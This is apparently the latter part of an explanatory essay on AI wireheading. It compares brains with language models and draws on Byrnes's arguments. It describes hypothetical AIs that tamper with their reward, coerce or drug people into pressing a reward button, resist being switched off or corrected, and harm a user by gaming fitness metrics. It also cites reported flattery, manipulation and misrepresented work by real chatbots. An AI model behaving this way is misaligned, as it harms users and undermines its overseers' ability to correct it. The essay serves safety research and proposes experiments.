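Brains also keep learning throughout life, while developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it. According to an essay in Asterisk, no current AI is capable of fully continuous learning. A large reward wouldn't change a released model's weights, so the model can't become addicted as a person can. For the same reason, it can't unlearn a behavior that is no longer rewarded. Shizgal's rats stopped pressing a disconnected lever within a few trials, but a model that learned to please graders may keep looking for a grader in ordinary use.

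Fixed weights also weaken Turner's argument that a learner would avoid its reward button to protect what it cares about. If a model's weights are fixed, pressing the button wouldn't change what the model cares about.

A brain has many competing sources of reward. Asterisk mentions food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. A person who spends all day on one pleasure gets hungry and lonely, so other rewards become more attractive. A language model's training often combines everything into a single score, which doesn't become less rewarding as the model gets more of it.

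Addicted people often want to stop wanting the drug, and one reader suggested to Byrnes that an AI might likewise treat its desire for the button as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that people want to stop because the drug is only one of many things their brains reward, and that a programmer could turn off an AI's other rewards first. If so, an AI with a single source of reward might have no reason to beg for limits on it, as the woman with the pain implant did with her device.

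An AI can also reach its reward signal more easily than a person can. People can directly reach their own reward systems only with drugs or a surgeon's help. An AI's reward comes from software, which a capable AI might be able to alter.

Natural selection may have eliminated the easiest forms of wireheading in animals, because an animal that could get the full reward of a meal by imagining one would soon starve. One critic of Byrnes argues that people's reluctance to wirehead comes from evolution, not from what they learn in their lifetimes. If so, an AI guided only by its own reinforcement would be drawn to its reward signal. Byrnes replies that a learner can refuse its first chance to wirehead without any help from evolution, because it judges that chance by the values it already has.

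That reply explains why many people never start, but it is less reassuring about AI training. A model makes a huge number of attempts in training and may find a way to tamper with its score by chance. If the tampering works, reinforcement will make it more likely. Developers can correct only the cases they notice.

So most of these differences make an AI more likely than a person to pursue reward. The main exceptions are the hidden reward and the fixed weights, and developers could change both.

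### How much do language models owe to reinforcement?

Both arguments assume that reinforcement shapes an AI roughly as much as it shapes a person. Byrnes thinks this isn't yet true of language models. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that they get most of their abilities by learning to predict human text.

A model trained to predict text can learn something from every word, whereas a pass-or-fail grade on a long answer carries at most one bit of information. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement used half the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information.

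In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates the point with partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. The last column shows how many times each stage doubles the model's chance of success:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | – |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement from human or AI approval | 1% | 3 |
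| Reinforcement from answers that a program can check | 30% | 5 |

Imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of the doublings. Reinforcement still matters a lot in practice, because a model that finds the proof 30 per cent of the time is far more useful than one that finds it once in a thousand attempts.

Byrnes also cites a study in which models without this reinforcement, given up to about 1,000 tries, could generally solve the same problems as models with it. He warns that the study is old and didn't use the best models. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues reported that reinforcement let models solve problems the original models never solved, but Byrnes doesn't think it proved that reinforcement taught them entirely new methods.

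*RL in Name Only*, a 2025 paper, gives another reason to question the comparison with animals. When researchers train language models by reinforcement, they often treat the model's situation as only the text so far, and each action as adding a word to it. The paper argues that this makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. This criticism applies less to models that use tools, because a program or website can respond in ways the model has to discover.

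Even if Byrnes is right about abilities, reinforcement could still have more than a small effect on a model's goals. One reader objected that goals may take very little information to specify. A taxi driver needs years to learn the streets, but one bit is enough to tell her which of two stations to drive to. Byrnes replied that imitation also supplies goals. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if it can use tools, such predictions can become actions.

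If Byrnes is right, a language model might refuse to wirehead because it writes as people write, and most people refuse. The reassuring conclusion would then be true of some current models, but not for the reason usually given, and it might stop being true as reinforcement increased. Byrnes thinks that reinforcement for success gradually weakens the decency a model gets from human text, though he doesn't know how fast. The growth of reward-seeking during o3's training fits his view, but this evidence comes from a single training run.

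### Why Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be different

Byrnes is more worried about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. It would learn continually by model-based reinforcement learning, as he thinks the brain does, and wouldn't copy human behaviour the way language models do. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against drawing conclusions about one from the other. He expects a superintelligent system of this kind in 5 to 25 years, but doesn't rule out an earlier or later date.

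People imitate one another too, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. You may be more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A language model that has only learned to predict text imitates without having to want to, because its predictions directly become its outputs.

Brain evidence on how reward shapes desire would apply much better to a brain-like AI than to a language model. The evidence on human restraint might not apply at all, because restraint depends on what the brain rewards. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that evolution gave people social instincts that make them care about others. He expects an AI without similar instincts to pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

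The human drives behind morality and following norms would be hard to copy in an AI. According to *Reward Function Design*, they respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. Someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover. If programmers can penalise an AI only for the lies they detect, it may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest.

Readers have objected that language models could become capable planners with human-like goals, because they start by imitating people. Byrnes replies that if the models went on learning independently for long enough, the influence of human text would fade. He also thinks that language models can't build up new knowledge over long periods as human societies do. By July 2026 they had produced new results in mathematics, but he points out that where the reasoning was published, mathematicians could understand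 it using existing ideas. This matters for predicting how far language models will advance, but it has little bearing on wireheading, because a model could tamper with its own score without developing new mathematical ideas.

### Should an AI try to give people more reward?

One proposal for making AI beneficial is to have it learn what people value and then promote it. But people value things in several ways, through their choices, their desires and the reward functions that drive their learning. In *AI alignment and human reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks whether an AI should aim at what people value through their reward functions.

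Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. People value food and some kinds of company from the start, but they have to learn to value books or a particular friend. He sees some reasons for optimism, since a life high in reward might contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. If people also find progress in learning rewarding, such a life would include knowledge and skill.

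An AI that set out to maximise human reward might wirehead us, because that could be easier than other ways of raising our reward signals. It might do this even if it had no interest in its own signal. In the standard theory, the "learner" receives its reward from outside, so it corresponds to only part of a person, and the rest of her brain counts as part of its surroundings. On this view, stimulating her brain with an electrode could give her a high-reward life. If reward is the same thing as pleasure, an experience machine could do it too.

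Butlin also doubts whether each person has a single reward function, since the brain may use several learning systems with different reward functions. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx discusses the possibility that human reward consists in achieving the goals we have acquired, such as seeing our children flourish. On that definition, a mother who refuses the experience machine isn't turning down reward, so her refusal couldn't support the reassuring argument. De Font Reaulx objects that this view makes it hard to explain where the goals came from, because learning a new goal seems to require already having something to aim at.

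### A weak drive in a powerful system

Most people like to feel good but care more about other things. An AI with the same balance could be dangerous if it can easily secure its own reward.

Suppose an AI values each finished task at 1 and each unit of reward at 0.01. It can finish 100 tasks and earn 100 units of reward, for a total of 100 + 1 = 101. If it abandons the tasks and tampers with its reward instead, it gets 1,000 units, worth 10, so it does the tasks. But if it can tamper and still finish the tasks, the total is 110, so it tampers. And if it can set its reward to a million units, worth 10,000, it tampers even if it has to abandon every task.

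A limit on how much the AI values reward would help. *Reward button alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 proposal to reward an AI with secret digital tokens. The first would give it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could get from tokens, and the second would give it 99 per cent of what remained. It would then have little to gain from a risky plan to seize thousands. But Bostrom noted that the AI might not trust people to keep providing the tokens. Byrnes adds that nobody currently knows how to give an AI such a precise goal.

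An AI that wanted to keep its reward safe would also have to guard against people who might turn it off. Byrnes thinks an AI that wanted its reward button pressed might force people to press it, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. An AI with only a weak desire for reward might not bother. But if it kept learning, its first success could strengthen that desire, just as a first dose can strengthen someone's desire for a drug.

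### Why the absence of the drive wouldn't make an AI safe

An AI can do harm without caring about its reward signal. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes imagines a user who asks an AI to improve her fitness. If the AI's reward depends on her heart rate, sleep and step count, it may come to care about those measurements. It could then force her to exercise endlessly, or attach her step counter to a paint shaker.

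*Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) links four kinds of training to different faults in current models:

| What training encourages | Fault that Byrnes expects | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Human vices | Microsoft's Bing chatbot trying to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Ruthlessly following the letter of the task | A hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face |
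| Approval from another model | Lying and trickery on hard tasks | Models trying to pass off poor work as good |

The scheme is rough. For example, one reader pointed out that imitation doesn't explain why the Bing chatbot was so much stranger than other models of its time. But a model could have any of these faults without wanting the reward number. It might flatter people only because flattery earned high scores in training.

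An AI that refuses to wirehead could still be a problem. A person who takes naltrexone to make alcohol less rewarding is protecting her current goals from the goals that reinforcement would give her. We usually admire this because we are on her side. Byrnes asks us to consider it from the position of a programmer who chose the reward. An AI that protected its current goals in the same way might alter its reward so that training could no longer correct it. If those goals were harmful, it would be more dangerous than an AI that simply wanted reward and would do useful work to get it.

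### What only tests on AI can settle

Evidence from animals and people supports three modest claims about learners trained by reward. First, a learner can come to value a direct source of reward enough to give up food and safety for it, although none of the evidence clearly shows a desire for the signal itself. Second, this doesn't always happen, even in learners that have tried the source. Third, experiencing the source usually matters more than knowing about it.

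Brains can't tell us how often such a desire will arise in AI, or how strong it will be. Experiments on AI systems could answer some of the open questions:

| Question | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| Can reading about reward take the place of experiencing it? | Remove text about rewards and graders from one model's reading, then give it and an ordinary model the same reinforcement. |
| Does it matter when a model first finds a way to tamper with its reward? | Give one copy the opportunity at the start of training and another only after long practice at honest work. |
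| Do the human concerns a model gets from text survive reinforcement? | Increase the reinforcement in stages, and test at each stage whether the model still keeps its promises when its grader rewards breaking them. |
| How much would a model give up for reward? | Let it raise its own reward, and steadily increase the cost to its task. |
| Would a model that keeps learning lose interest in a source of reward that stops paying? | Let it go on learning after the source has stopped, and compare it with a copy whose weights are fixed. |

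The hardest case to test is an AI that could take permanent control of its reward. When a model tampers with its score in a laboratory, researchers can correct it and try again. Outside the laboratory, a more capable AI might need to succeed only once, and researchers can't learn whether it would try by testing a model too weak to carry out such a plan.
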